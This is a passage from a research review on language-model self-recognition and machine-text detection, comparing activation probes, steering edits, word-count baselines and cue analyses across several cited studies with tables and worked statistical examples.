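where θ is the angle between the two weight vectors. Suppose both vectors have length 1 and cos θ is 0.5. The log-odds then increase by 50. If the model's own log-odds were −8, which makes "other" about 3,000 times as probable as "self", they become 42, and the answer changes to "self".

At this strength, the edit makes the model's answer follow the classifier's decision, regardless of the model's original preference. The accuracy after editing is therefore in effect the classifier's accuracy. Zhou and colleagues also found that making the edit stronger than 100 hardly changed Qwen's accuracy, as expected when the answers already follow the classifier.

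The higher accuracy therefore does not show that the model gained access to information about authorship. Zhou and colleagues make a similar objection to Ackerman and Panickssery's steering, which made the model claim or deny writing a text regardless of who wrote it. Zhou and colleagues' own edit gets more answers right only because a classifier trained on labelled texts determines the direction of the edit for each text.

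Their results show a gap between the classifier and the model's own answers. In telling Qwen's texts from human ones, for example, the classifier is right 99.5% of the time and Qwen 46.2%. The classifiers' accuracy is lower, between 60% and 86%, when the other texts come from a different open model. Much of what separates a model's own texts from human ones is therefore probably common to machine text. The high accuracies against ChatGPT don't rule this out, since those texts come from an early version of ChatGPT and may differ in obvious ways such as length or formatting.

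The linear probe in *LLM Self-Recognition* correctly identified about 98% of Llama-3.1-8B's own summaries. Zhou and colleagues got weaker results with this model and attribute them to its limited capacity for self-recognition. However, they used different texts, a different kind of classifier, and only the last layer, any of which could explain the weaker results even if the model has no such limit.

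### Does the output layer lose the information?

To explain why models answer so badly, Zhou and colleagues argue that the output layer loses the information. This layer converts the final vector h into a probability for every token in the vocabulary:

P = softmax(Wh + b).

Each row of W is one token's weight vector, and softmax turns the tokens' scores into probabilities, P, that add up to 1. The paper argues that P must contain much less information about authorship than h, because softmax can't be inverted and W has limited rank, so it can pass on only a limited number of independent directions.

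The mathematics does not support this. As with the answer log-odds, the normalisation cancels when we subtract one log probability from another. For any two tokens i and j with weight vectors wᵢ and wⱼ,

log Pᵢ − log Pⱼ = (wᵢ − wⱼ) · h + bᵢ − bⱼ.

Every pair of tokens gives one linear equation for the unknown entries of h. Llama-3.1-8B has about 128,000 tokens in its vocabulary and h has 4,096 entries, so there are far more equations than unknowns. The equations determine h completely unless some direction in activation space changes every token's score by the same amount, which is unlikely in a trained model. Apart from rounding, the full set of probabilities therefore contains the same information about authorship as h.

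The information disappears when one looks only at the two answer words. An invented model with three tokens and a two-number vector shows how. Let the weight vectors be (1, 0) for "yes", (0, 1) for "no" and (0, 0) for "maybe", with no offsets. Suppose h is (2, 2) for the model's own texts and (0, 0) for everyone else's. The probabilities are then:

| Text | Yes | No | Maybe | Log-odds of "yes" against "no" |
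|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own | 0.468 | 0.468 | 0.063 | 0 |
| Other | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0 |

The probability of "maybe" identifies the author every time, but the log-odds between "yes" and "no" are zero in both cases. In a real model, these log-odds depend on a single direction, u = w_yes − w_no. If the vectors for two texts differ only in directions perpendicular to u, the log-odds are the same for both, but a probe can separate them easily.

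Zhou and colleagues' own measurements are also evidence against the idea that the output layer loses the information about authorship. When they gave Qwen the texts without a question, its output probabilities clearly differed between its own texts, human texts and ChatGPT's. The same output layer produced those probabilities, so it doesn't always destroy the information.

They support their explanation with the finding that the differences shrink sharply when the prompt asks who wrote the text. They measured these differences with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares two sets of probabilities and gives little weight to improbable tokens. A yes-or-no question puts most of the probability on a few answer words whatever the text, and this alone makes the output probabilities more alike. Authorship could still affect the log probabilities of the remaining tokens without changing the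 divergence much.

Another of their observations fits better with a signal for Qwen's own style than with a general detector of machine text. In two-dimensional plots of Qwen's final vectors, asking Qwen whether it wrote the text makes its own texts stand out more from the rest, while human and ChatGPT texts become harder to tell apart. A general detector should place ChatGPT's texts near Qwen's. But such plots distort distances, so the pattern needs to be tested with a probe that has to separate Qwen's texts from those of models absent from the probe's training data.

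### Telling one's own text from other models' text

*Know Thyself?* (Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) included no human texts. Ten models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, each wrote 100 texts of about 100 words and 100 of about 500 words. Every model then judged all the texts, first saying whether it had written each one and then choosing the author from a list of the ten models.

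On the yes-or-no question, average accuracy was 82.1% for the short texts and 72.3% for the long ones. Both are below the 90% that a model would get by always saying "no", because only one text in ten is the judge's own. But this comparison is a poor test of whether the answers carry information. A model that recognised half of its own texts and wrongly claimed 10% of the others would have an accuracy of only 86%, even though its d' would be about 1.3, compared with 0 for a model that always said "no".

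Bai and colleagues also report F1 scores, which were below 30% for every model. Always answering "yes" would give an F1 of 18%, so some of these scores may reflect a little real recognition. For example, a model with 30% hits and 8% false alarms would have an F1 of about 30% and a d' of about 0.9. The verdicts were clearly poor, but without log-odds or confidence ratings we can't tell how much information they were based on. DeepSeek, Qwen, GPT-5 and Grok almost never answered "yes", while GLM did so for nearly half of the texts.

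Choosing the author from the list of ten models was harder still, with accuracy between 10.3% and 10.9%, compared with 10% for random guessing. Only four or five of the ten models ever named themselves. The models chose a GPT or Claude model for 94.0% of short texts and 97.7% of long ones, although GPT and Claude models had written only 40% of the texts. GPT-4.1 always named itself, so it was right only about its own texts. In the yes-or-no task, telling the models which ten candidates there were made little difference.

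The models' explanations suggest that some of the errors come from how they connect styles with names. Several associated good writing with GPT and Claude. In one case, GPT-5 attributed the phrase "not merely X but Y" to Claude, but Gemini wrote the text and used "not merely" more often than any other model in the test. GPT-5 also dismissed "gpt-5" as a model that did not exist yet. In a separate test, however, every model except GLM always named its own family correctly when asked who it was, so ignorance of their own names can't explain most of the failures.

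Companies may also train their models to avoid claiming authorship, as Bai and colleagues acknowledge. In one denial, GPT-5 wrote that it should not claim a text without being certain. Such caution would raise the model's threshold for answering "yes" without changing how well it ranks the texts. The ten models also date from 2025 or earlier, and Desai and colleagues found that models have since improved greatly at the related task of judging whether a text is machine-made.

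Models do better when they can compare parts of one text. Zhu, Bassman and colleagues had one model write a story and another change part of it, then asked the first model to find the change (*Detecting Foreign Content in Self-Generated Text*). Six frontier models consistently did better than chance on 36,000 stories, though accuracy varied a lot between pairs of models. As in paired presentation, the model can look for a difference between two styles without first knowing which is its own.

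A model's predictions can also differ on its own text when nobody asks about authorship. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) measures entropy, the uncertainty in a model's next-word probabilities. Five post-trained models were given their own and each other's answers to the same 20 prompts, and every model had lower entropy on its own answers than on any other model's.

In a wider comparison, the effect was essentially absent in models with about two billion parameters and reached 0.1 to 0.4 in models with about 70 billion. A general difference between human and machine text can't explain it, since the comparison texts came from other models. The lower entropy may still not mean that a model recognizes its own text, because its answers consist of words it considered likely, and the next word may be easier to predict after such words.

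Models can also represent a text's place in the conversation separately from its style. *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* (2026) reports that 13 of 25 open models have a "self-index", a pattern in their activations that marks text in the model's own role, such as the assistant's side of a chat, even if someone else wrote it. The researchers distinguish this from the ability to recognise the model's own earlier messages. A probe trained to find a model's own messages in ordinary chats could therefore succeed by detecting the role. To test for authorship, researchers would have to put the model's own texts and texts by others in the same role.

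## Does a successful probe show that the model represents an author?

No, a successful probe shows only that the human and machine texts in a collection differ in ways that the model's activations reflect. In Laubrock's three collections, a classifier that only counts words separates human from machine texts about as well as the probes do, and most probes trained on news articles tend to score human chat messages as more machine-like than machine ones. Quaremba and colleagues found that probes trained on different collections point in similar directions, which is some evidence for a general signal of machine text. Their tests don't distinguish such a signal from stylistic habits that many machine texts share.

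### Three claims

The statement that a model represents who wrote a text can mean three different things:

- Text cues: the activations carry properties such as word choice or sentence length, which differ between the human and machine texts of one collection.
- A shared feature: the activations contain one feature that means "machine-written", and it means the same in news articles, chat messages and textbook summaries.
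- Use: the model's answers or other behaviour depend on that feature.

A probe that succeeds on new texts and fails when trained on shuffled labels is enough to show that the activations carry text cues. Showing a shared feature requires a single direction that ranks texts correctly in very different collections, including some where ordinary cues reverse. For example, the machine texts might be more formal than the human ones in one collection and less formal in another. The direction should also do better than a classifier that sees only the words.

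To show that the model uses the information a probe detects, researchers have to change the activations and observe what the model does. Ackerman and Panickssery did this with their self-recognition vector, which controlled the model's claims of authorship. Such an experiment can still mislead because, as Laubrock warns, the change may affect the output through an unintended pathway.

A probe can appear to detect one property while actually detecting another. Laubrock trained probes to separate true from false statements about which country a city is in, then applied them to negated statements ("The city of X is not in Y"). In the base versions of OLMo 2 and Apertus, the probes tended to score false negated statements as truer than true ones, with d' values of −1.28 and −1.43. They had apparently learned to detect whether the city is in the country named, which matches the truth of the statement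 only when it isn't negated. An authorship probe can fail in the same way if some other property coincides with authorship in its training texts.

### How far word counts go

Laubrock compared the probes with several simpler classifiers, using the same training and test texts. One counts words and pairs of adjacent words, and gives less weight to those that occur in most texts. Another does the same with sequences of two to four characters. A third uses 14 surface statistics, including text length, sentence length and punctuation.

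The last comparison is a probe on the model's input embeddings, the fixed vectors that the model looks up for each token before its first layer runs. Averaging these vectors over a text discards word order, so the probe can only use which tokens occur and how often.

On the chat messages, a classifier using word counts reaches a d' of 1.73 (95% confidence interval 1.44 to 2.06) and one using the input embeddings reaches 1.48. The median for probes two thirds of the way through the networks is 1.35. On the newspaper segments and textbook summaries, the word-count classifiers have AUCs of at least 0.99, compared with 0.97 and 0.996 for the median probe. Separating these texts therefore does not require any of the computation that a language model performs in its layers.

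The layers may still add something. The median of 1.35 comes from the last position of the prompt, after the question, and some information about the text may not reach that position. Probes on the text positions have d' values from 1.30 to 2.48 on the chats, depending on the model and layer. The best of them beat the word counts, but the highest of so many values is partly luck. On the genuine and invented hotel reviews, the probes' d' values of about 2.5 to 3.0 are slightly higher than the 2.44 for word counts.

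The cues to authorship in the chats are ordinary properties of the text. Laubrock measured 34 properties of each message and found that the machine messages have more verbs and adverbs, a more varied vocabulary and longer sentences than the students' messages, which have more adjectives, proper nouns and long words. Each property typical of machine messages correlates with authorship at only 0.16 to 0.23. On new messages, predictions from all 34 properties together correlate with authorship at 0.40.

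The probes weight these properties much as the best prediction of authorship does. When the probe scores and the authorship labels are each predicted from the 34 properties, the two sets of predictions have a correlation between 0.69 and 0.78. This would be expected of any classifier trained on the labels, so it shows only that the activations contain the cues. Laubrock therefore describes the results as being about ordinary cues, not a deep representation of authorship.

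Quaremba and colleagues did not compare their probes with a detector that uses only word counts. RoBERTa receives only the text, but it is also a language model with its own activations, so its results don't show how well word counts alone would perform. The probes outperformed RoBERTa, which shows that they are good detectors, but they may still depend entirely on style.

### When a probe trained on news reads chats

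If activations contained a single feature for machine text and every probe found it, a probe trained on one kind of text would also work on others. Laubrock tested this by applying classifiers trained on news to the chats, and classifiers trained on the chats to news. Some of the news classifiers were trained on the local newspaper segments, and others on 400 texts based on an Austrian daily, *Der Standard*, for which Qwen3 8B and Gemma 3 12B wrote the machine articles.

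| Trained on | Tested on | Classifier | d' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newspaper segments | Chats | Gemma 3 probes, last position | −0.46 (median) |
| Newspaper segments | Chats | Gemma 3 probes, text positions | −0.48 (median) |
| Newspaper segments | Chats | OLMo 2 probe, text positions | −0.11 |
| Austrian news | Chats | OLMo 2 probe, text positions | −0.44 |
| Austrian news | Chats | Word counts | −0.53 |
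| Austrian news | Chats | Character sequences | −0.55 |
| Chats | Newspaper segments | Probes | 0.37 to 0.87 (medians) |

A d' of −0.46 corresponds to an AUC of 0.37. Probes on Qwen3 also ranked the chats in the wrong order, but the OLMo 2 probe trained on the newspaper segments was too close to chance to show either the right or the wrong order.

The local newspaper's human articles are all by one journalist, so a probe trained on them may have learned that person's habits. The Austrian articles, from a national newspaper, produced the same reversal, which makes this explanation less likely. The word counts, which use no activations, also reversed, so the reversal must come from the texts, and a probe that detects the texts' cues accurately will reproduce it.

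Machine texts are more formal than human texts in some collections and less formal in others. Laubrock scored formality using average word length, the share of long words and the share of capitalised nouns. In the textbook summaries, the machine texts are more formal, and ranking texts by formality gives an AUC of 0.70. In the chats and the newspaper segments, the machine texts are less formal, with AUCs of 0.40 and 0.39. Because formality differs in the same direction in chats and news, it can't explain why news probes fail on chats, and other cues must differ between the two collections.

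EditLens, which detects AI editing, also performs differently across collections. In Laubrock's tests it was almost perfect on the German textbook summaries but close to chance on the chats. Quaremba and colleagues used a version built on a different model and got an AUC of 0.31 on English news from DetectRL, which means it tended to score the human articles as more machine-like than the machine-written ones. This may be partly because DetectRL includes machine texts altered to evade detection.

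### Why transfer can fail in only one direction

Probes trained on the chats rank the newspaper segments in the right order, though not very well, while most probes trained on news rank the chats in reverse order. The angle between the news and chat directions can't explain this asymmetry. Laubrock reports that its cosine is about −0.2, where 1 means the same direction, 0 a right angle and −1 the opposite direction.

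If the texts in a class varied equally in all directions, a borrowed direction would have a d' of

d'(borrowed) = d'(own) · cos θ,

where θ is the angle between the borrowed direction and the collection's own. For the chats this gives 1.35 × −0.2 = −0.27, which has the right sign. For the newspaper segments it gives 2.66 × −0.2 = −0.53, but the measured values are positive. So the assumption of equal variation must be wrong.

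In an invented example, texts vary in two properties, variety of vocabulary and use of adjectives. In the news, machine texts score 1 unit higher than human texts on both, and each property has a standard deviation of 1. In the chats, machine messages score 1 unit higher than human messages on variety but 1.5 units lower on adjectives, and the standard deviations are 1 and 2. The differences between the class means are (1, 1) for the news and (1, −1.5) for the chats, and the cosine between them is −0.2.

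Linear discriminant analysis divides each difference by the variance. This gives the news classifier weights of (1, 1), and in the chats it scores machine messages 0.5 lower than human ones, for a d' of −0.22. The chat classifier's weights are (1, −0.375), with little weight on adjectives because they vary so much in the chats. In the news, it scores machine texts 0.625 higher than human ones, for a d' of 0.59.

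In this example, variety of vocabulary alone would give a d' of 1 in both collections. The collections therefore share a useful feature, but the news classifier mixes it with a cue that is valid only for news. Laubrock concludes that no single authorship direction holds across text types. The transfer results support only the weaker conclusion that a direction found in one text type may not hold in another. A probe trained on both types might still find a direction that holds in both.

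The cosine is also weak evidence by itself. In another of Laubrock's comparisons, which used a fine-tuned OLMo 2, 95% of random directions had cosines of up to 0.43. The evidence for a reversal is therefore the negative d' values, whose confidence intervals exclude zero for the three classifiers trained on Austrian news.

### The case for a shared direction

Quaremba and colleagues compared the probe directions from all 16 of their subsets at layer 16 of Llama-3-8B, where the probes transferred best. Cosine similarities were high between subsets of the same benchmark and moderate between benchmarks. The researchers also drew a line from the centre of the human texts to the centre of the machine texts in each DetectRL subject area. These lines were roughly parallel, though Reddit's differed most from the others. The researchers point out that the subsets also differ in text length, style and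 the use of evasion attacks, any of which could change the direction.

If the formula for a borrowed direction held exactly, a moderate cosine would be enough for useful transfer. With a cosine of 0.5, a probe's d' would fall from 3 on its own texts to 1.5, which corresponds to an AUC of 0.86. But Quaremba and colleagues do not report the cosines that random directions would give, so it is hard to say how much a moderate similarity between benchmarks means.

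Transfer between languages is stronger evidence because word counts can't explain it when the languages share almost no words, as with Russian and Chinese posts. The averaged probe has a mean AUC of 0.87 on Chinese social media posts when trained on English, German or Russian ones. Quaremba and colleagues take this as a sign that the direction does not depend on the language. But emoji, links, punctuation and post length carry over between languages, and a classifier using only such surface statistics would show how much they contribute. The joint probe, which combines all layers in one regression, failed to transfer from Russian to Chinese.

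### Does a graded score mean a graded feature?

The correlation between the averaged probe's score and the amount of AI editing could be a sign of a graded feature. Quaremba and colleagues measured it on a collection of human texts that language models had polished to four degrees, from extremely minor to major. They drew 200 texts of each degree and compared every edited text with its original in three ways:

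- Semantic similarity measures how close the two versions are in meaning, as the cosine between their embedding vectors.
- Levenshtein distance counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one version into the other.
- Jaccard distance is the share of the combined vocabulary that occurs in only one of the versions.

The averaged probe correlated strongly with all three measures, and the joint probe correlated moderately with them. A second collection of edited texts showed the same pattern, with a smaller difference between the two probes.

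Quaremba and colleagues interpret this correlation as evidence of a continuous spectrum of "machineness" in the activations. But a classifier that only adds up word cues would produce a similar scale. If a model replaces 30% of the words in a text with words it prefers, the sum of the cues moves roughly 30% of the way towards the sum for a fully machine-written version. The correlation is therefore equally consistent with the text-cue claim and with a shared feature.

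It would be more informative to have professional editors polish the same texts by a similar amount. If the probe's score rose as much as it does after AI editing, the score would measure polish. If it rose only after AI editing, it would measure something more closely tied to machine authorship.

### How both findings could be true

Quaremba and colleagues' study and Laubrock's differ in almost every part of the procedure, including the languages, the token positions and whether the prompt asks a question, as well as in the amount of text. Laubrock's newspaper segments come from only 14 articles, and a direction estimated from so few picks up more features specific to those articles.

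Moving from newspaper articles to 25-word chat messages also changes much more than the moves within one benchmark that Quaremba and colleagues tested. Many of the machine messages imitated a particular student's style, which removes some of the usual tendencies of machine text and may reverse others.

The structure of the activations allows for both results. When Quaremba and colleagues plotted texts from several subject areas and generators, each area and each generator formed its own cluster, with human and machine texts separated inside it. The direction of that separation can be similar in neighbouring clusters and different in distant ones. Vishnyakov and Gaintseva's detector transferred from one benchmark to another, but both benchmarks contained English text, and simple counts of stylistic features also did fairly well on them.

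To settle the question, researchers could train a probe on all but one of many collections, test it on the one left out, and repeat this until each collection had been left out once. They would keep the model, token position and number of texts the same. Some of the collections would need to have ordinary cues that point in opposite directions, as formality does in the chats and the textbook summaries. Researchers would also run a word-count classifier on the same training and test texts.

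If a shared feature exists, the probe should rank the texts in every new collection correctly and outperform word counts where the cues reverse. A probe that has learned only a mixture of cues should fall to chance or below on some of the new collections. The test needs new collections because a probe with thousands of adjustable weights can almost always find a direction that fits all its training collections.

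### The controls a probe needs

Each control rules out a different way for a probe to succeed without reading authorship.

Shuffling the labels reduced Laubrock's probes to chance. This control tests the procedure, because the probes might still have scored above chance if information had leaked from the training texts to the test texts. But shuffled labels follow no pattern, so the control doesn't show how easily a probe can learn an irrelevant one.

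Control tasks help test whether a probe's accuracy reflects what the model represents or only the probe's own ability to learn labels. Hewitt and Liang introduced them in 2019 in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, for probes that identify grammatical properties of words. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random label, which stayed the same wherever the word occurred, and trained the probe to predict these labels. A probe that learns the random labels nearly as well as the grammatical ones is flexible enough to learn almost anything, so its success is weak evidence of how the model represents grammar. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between the probe's accuracy on the grammatical labels and its accuracy on the random ones selectivity.

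A control task for authorship could split the vocabulary at random into two halves and label each text by the half that supplies more of its words. Activations carry information about words, so a probe might learn this meaningless split quite well. If it were about as accurate on this task as on authorship, its success on authorship would be weak evidence that the model represents an author.

Keeping topics and authors separate prevents a probe from recognising the subject of a text or the person who wrote it. Matching length matters because machine texts are often longer, although length explained little of the probe's success in *LLM Self-Recognition*. Text-only baselines show how much of a probe's success requires a language model.

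The table shows which controls the two main studies ran.

| Control | Laubrock | Quaremba and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | Yes, AUC 0.50 | No |
| Control task with arbitrary labels | No | No |
| New topics | An original and its machine versions always stay together | In transfers between subject areas |
| New authors | For word counts on the chats | In transfers between generating models |
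| Similar length | Chats cut to 25 words, news articles written to the original's length | In one test, on shortened arXiv abstracts |
| Text-only baselines | Words, characters, surface statistics, input embeddings | Other detectors, no word counts |
| Own against another model's activations | No | No |

### Comparing a model with an outside observer

The last control in the table matters most for self-recognition. If a probe on Llama's activations can identify Llama's texts, this may be because Llama's style is easy for any model to recognise. To find out, researchers can train a second probe on another model's activations for the same texts and labels. The comparison would suggest that Llama has information an outside observer lacks only if the probe on Llama's activations is more accurate.

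In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Ein-Dor and colleagues (2026) used this design to study a different property, whether a model will answer a question correctly. They recorded the activations of three models, each with seven to nine billion parameters, as the models read questions. To predict whether a given model would answer correctly, they trained one probe on that model's own activations and others on the activations of the other two models and of an embedding model.

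Across all the questions, probes on a model's own activations had little or no advantage over outside probes. The outside probes did as well for all three models in maths and for two of the three on factual questions. But the models succeeded or failed together on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of maths questions, so an outside probe could do well by predicting whether the model whose activations it used would succeed.

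Ashuach and colleagues then tested the same probes only on questions where one model was right and the other wrong. They did not retrain the probes, because a probe trained on these questions could have learned to predict whether the outside model was right and reverse the answer. On the factual questions, each model's own activations now had a small but consistent advantage. In a version of the test that also included a 32-billion-parameter model, the advantage was 0.015 to 0.034 AUC on two of the three factual datasets and less consistent on the third.

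The advantage on factual questions was near zero in the early layers and grew with depth, which fits the idea that it comes from each model's attempt to recall a fact. In maths there was still no advantage, and on one of the two maths datasets the outside probes did better at most depths. Ashuach and colleagues conclude that whether a maths problem is too hard for a model can be judged from outside, because the difficulty lies in the problem.

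Whether a person or a machine wrote a text also does not depend on the model reading it, so there is little reason to expect any particular model to have an advantage. The available results are consistent with this. When Quaremba and colleagues replaced Llama-3-8B with a Qwen model of the same size, the AUC on the four Wikipedia tasks rose by 0.01 to 0.03. None of the models that Laubrock probed had written the texts in the three main collections, yet the activations of all of them contained information about whether a person or a machine wrote the text.

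Comparing models' activations would be more informative for the question "Did this model write the text?", because the answer differs for each model. The comparison texts should also be by language models, as in other tests of self-recognition. If Qwen's activations identified Llama's texts as well as Llama's own did, the probe would have found a style that is detectable from outside Llama. If Llama's activations did better, that would show they carry something specific to Llama, though it might only be the probability Llama assigns to each word. A perplexity baseline would be needed to check this.

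## Why do the answers not follow what the probe finds?

The best-supported explanation is that small models associate the answer "AI" with the wrong properties of a text. On Laubrock's chat messages, most of the post-trained models treated a formal style as a sign of machine writing, even though the students wrote more formally than the machines. A misplaced threshold explains why many models give nearly every text the same answer, but not why they rank the texts at or below chance. The activations might also hold the information in a form that the model cannot put into words. Experiments on other tasks make this plausible, but no known study has tested it for authorship.

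### A misplaced threshold

Villuri and colleagues argue that most of what researchers call hidden knowledge is already present in a model's answer log-odds and is lost only when a threshold turns them into an answer. Their clearest case is Qwen3-0.6B, the small model that answered "yes" to every logic question even though its log-odds ranked the conclusions fairly well. Its average log-odds were 4.6 standard deviations above zero, the point where the answer changes, so even the conclusions with the lowest log-odds got a "yes".

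The researchers then varied the phrasing, the answer words and the order of the options in the questions they put to five models. Across 90 combinations with meaningful answer words, accuracy fell as the average log-odds moved away from zero, with a rank correlation of −0.93. When the average was more than about two standard deviations from zero, accuracy was at chance however well the model ranked the conclusions. The ranking depended much less on the prompt. Within each model, the AUC of the log-odds varied two to eight times less than accuracy did.

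This kind of error is easy to correct. Subtracting the median log-odds from every score raised the smallest model's accuracy as much as fitting a threshold did, and required knowing only that half of the conclusions were valid. Moving the threshold would also help Claude Opus 4.6, which called few of Laubrock's chat messages AI-written although its confidence ratings ranked them fairly well. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* notes that two models with the same AUC can have very different criteria and so need different corrections.

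When a model's answers carry no information, Villuri and colleagues compare the AUC of its log-odds with that of a probe to find out why:

| Diagnosis | AUC of log-odds | AUC of probe | What should help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misplaced threshold | High | High | Moving the threshold |
| Information present, but not in the log-odds | Near 0.5 | High | Access to the activations |
| No information found | Low | Low | Nothing |

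In Laubrock's median results for the textbook summaries, the log-odds were at chance and the probes were nearly perfect, which fits the second row. On the chats, several models' log-odds ranked texts in the wrong order, and the table has no row for that result. These cases are Laubrock's main objection to the threshold account, because moving a threshold can't make d' negative.

Villuri and colleagues found one kind of reversal when they replaced "yes" and "no" with arbitrary letters, "B" for a conclusion that follows and "A" for one that doesn't. With one order of the options, Qwen3-4B's log-odds had an AUC of 0.03. The model could still tell valid from invalid conclusions but swapped the letters, and changing the threshold could not correct the swap.

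Laubrock's models probably did not mix up "Mensch" ("human") and "KI" ("AI") in this way, because that would reverse the ranking in every collection. With the same prompt and answer words, post-trained Gemma 3 12B has a d' of −0.81 on the chats but 0.68 on the textbook summaries, so the reversal must depend on the texts.

Reversed rankings also occur outside authorship. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) compares how well probes and measures of a model's uncertainty detect errors in reasoning. For a Qwen3-4B model that reasons before it answers, one of the uncertainty measures, peak entropy, had an AUC of 0.308, so it tended to be lower when there was an error. As with authorship, the choice of threshold can't explain the reversal.

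### Following the wrong cues

The psychologist Egon Brunswik developed the lens model in the 1950s to describe judgments about things the judge cannot observe directly. The judge relies on cues, which are observable properties that may be related to the truth. A cue is valid if it correlates with the truth, and the judge uses it if it correlates with the judgments. Poor judgments can come from a lack of valid cues or from misusing the cues.

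Laubrock applied this model to the 300 chat messages and the 34 text properties that help predict who wrote them. One linear regression predicts authorship from the properties, and another predicts a language model's log-odds from the same properties. The matching index, G, is the correlation between the two sets of predictions. It is 1 if the properties have the same relative weights in both regressions, 0 if the two sets of weights are unrelated, and −1 if they are exactly opposite.

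The matching index is part of an equation for the correlation r between a model's log-odds and the true authorship:

r = G · R_e · R_s + C · √(1 − R_e²) · √(1 − R_s²)

R_e measures how well the properties predict authorship, R_s measures how well they predict the log-odds, and C measures any agreement between authorship and the log-odds that the properties don't capture. On new messages, R_e is 0.40. If R_s is 0.7, C is 0 and G is −0.6, then r is −0.17, which corresponds to a d' of about −0.4 in this collection. A model can therefore rank the texts in the wrong order even if it registers every property accurately, because it weights the properties wrongly when judging authorship.

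For most post-trained models, G was clearly negative on new messages:

- Gemma 3 4B: −0.49
- Gemma 3 12B: −0.58
- Qwen3 8B: −0.61
- Apertus 1.5 8B, after its first stage of post-training: −0.57

These models tended to answer "AI" for texts with long words, many adjectives and nouns, and low readability. In this collection, however, long words and adjectives were more typical of the students. In post-trained Gemma 3 12B, for example, the log-odds for "AI" correlated at 0.24 with average word length and at 0.27 with the use of adjectives. In the base model, both correlations were close to zero. Qwen3 differs because its base model already had a G of −0.53.

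OLMo 2 weighted the properties the other way after its first stage of post-training, with a G of 0.37. It is also the only post-trained model with a positive d' on the chats under the plain prompt. This fits the idea that how a model weights the properties determines whether it ranks the messages correctly.

Laubrock suggests that the models may have an outdated stereotype of AI text. Earlier assistants wrote in a formal, elaborate and impersonal style, and many texts about AI describe its writing that way. But GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 wrote these messages to sound like a private group chat. In tests by Yuan and colleagues, DeepSeek-V3 called GPT-3.5's texts machine-made far more often than those by the much newer Claude Opus 4.7, which is consistent with this explanation.

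Familiarity with assistant style is a less likely explanation. If models judged text resembling their own formal style to be human, they would make the opposite error. The surface features that students named as signs of AI, such as dashes and perfect capitalisation, don't explain the errors either. These features were barely related to authorship in the 25-word messages, and the models' answers barely depended on them.

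The textbook summaries also test the stereotype, because the machine texts there are more formal than the human ones. A model that always takes formality as a sign of AI should rank them correctly, and ranking by formality alone gives a d' of about 0.74. Gemma 3 12B comes close, at 0.68. OLMo 2, which seems to have the opposite preference, has a d' of −0.44. But Gemma 3 4B, which should do well, is at −0.49, and Qwen3 and Apertus are at chance. A fixed formality rule therefore explains the chats better than the textbook summaries, on which Laubrock did not run the cue analysis.

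The analysis is also correlational. Texts with long words tend to be harder to read, so a regression can't show whether word length or reading difficulty affects the answer. Researchers could test this by replacing long words with short synonyms in the same message and checking whether the log-odds for "AI" fall.

Models also followed the wrong cues when they judged the public hotel reviews. Of the 15 properties Laubrock used, the most valid cue was the rate of first-person pronouns, which are more common in the invented reviews. The post-trained models ignored it. They treated long, detailed reviews as genuine, although length and detail had almost no correlation (0.03) with whether a review was genuine. The base models mostly reacted to whether a review was positive or negative. This difference explained between 41% and 90% of the variance in their judgments, even though positive and negative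 reviews were equally common among the genuine and the invented ones. Answers that follow an irrelevant cue have a d' near zero, while answers that follow a valid cue in the wrong direction have a negative d'.

### What labelled examples correct

If a model uses the wrong criteria for machine text, correctly labelled examples should improve its ranking. Sixteen examples reliably improved it in most of Laubrock's conditions. The table shows the change in d' for the models Laubrock tested with sixteen examples in both versions.

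| Texts | Model | Change in base model | Change in post-trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chats | Gemma 3 4B | 0.69 | 0.45 |
| Chats | OLMo 2 7B | 0.55 | 0.01 |
| Chats | Qwen3 8B | 0.83 | 0.63 |
| Textbook | Gemma 3 4B | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Textbook | Qwen3 8B | −0.13 | 0.18 |

When Villuri and colleagues gave Qwen3-0.6B four worked examples in the logic task, its accuracy rose from 50% to 82%, but the AUC of its log-odds rose only from 0.880 to 0.893. The average log-odds fell from 4.64 to 0.01 standard deviations above the threshold. The examples had mainly shifted the log-odds relative to the threshold, with little change to the ranking. In Laubrock's tests, examples improved the ranking, so they must have changed how the answers depended on the properties of the texts.

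Laubrock concludes that the models fail partly because they associate the wrong properties with AI, and that information can correct this. The examples show the model which label goes with each property, as training labels do for a probe, but don't teach it to detect new properties. The improvement therefore supports the view that some of the probe's advantage comes from being trained on labels.

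Labelled examples in the prompt did not make the models' answers as accurate as the probe. The post-trained versions of Gemma 3 4B and Qwen3 still ranked the chats below chance with sixteen examples, and the post-trained OLMo 2 gained almost nothing from them. Sixteen texts may be too few to override an established association, or the models may be poor at learning such a subtle pattern from a prompt. Training a probe on the same sixteen texts would help separate these explanations. If the probe did no better than the model, the small number of labels would be enough to explain the remaining gap, but a much better result would mean that the model was making poor use of its examples.

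Reasoning might correct part of the failure too. When Villuri and colleagues let Qwen3-0.6B reason at length before answering, its accuracy reached 90%, compared with 81% with a corrected threshold. Laubrock's models had to answer immediately, so their results don't show how reasoning would affect their answers on the same texts.

### How answers respond to a stated share of machine texts

Laubrock's prompts with a stated share of machine texts also show whether the models shift their log-odds by the right amount. A judge who believes the stated share should combine it with the evidence from the text. By Bayes' rule, the log-odds after reading a text are

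log [P(AI | text) / P(human | text)] = log [P(text | AI) / P(text | human)] + log [P(AI) / P(human)].

The first term on the right is the evidence from the text, and the second is the prior log-odds, which depend only on the stated share. Raising that share from 20% to 80% changes the prior log-odds by

ln(0.8/0.2) − ln(0.2/0.8) = ln 16 ≈ 2.77.

The table shows each model's average increase in log-odds, in nats (natural-log units), with the standard deviation across texts in brackets. An ideal judge's log-odds would increase by 2.77 nats for every text, so the standard deviation would be zero.

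| Model | Base model | Post-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.18 (0.08) | 10.65 (1.54) |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.50 (0.11) | 10.93 (2.34) |
| Qwen3 8B | 1.40 (0.27) | 3.67 (0.46) |
| OLMo 2 7B | 1.00 (0.18) | 5.39 (0.89) |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 0.41 (0.14) | 6.25 (2.01) |
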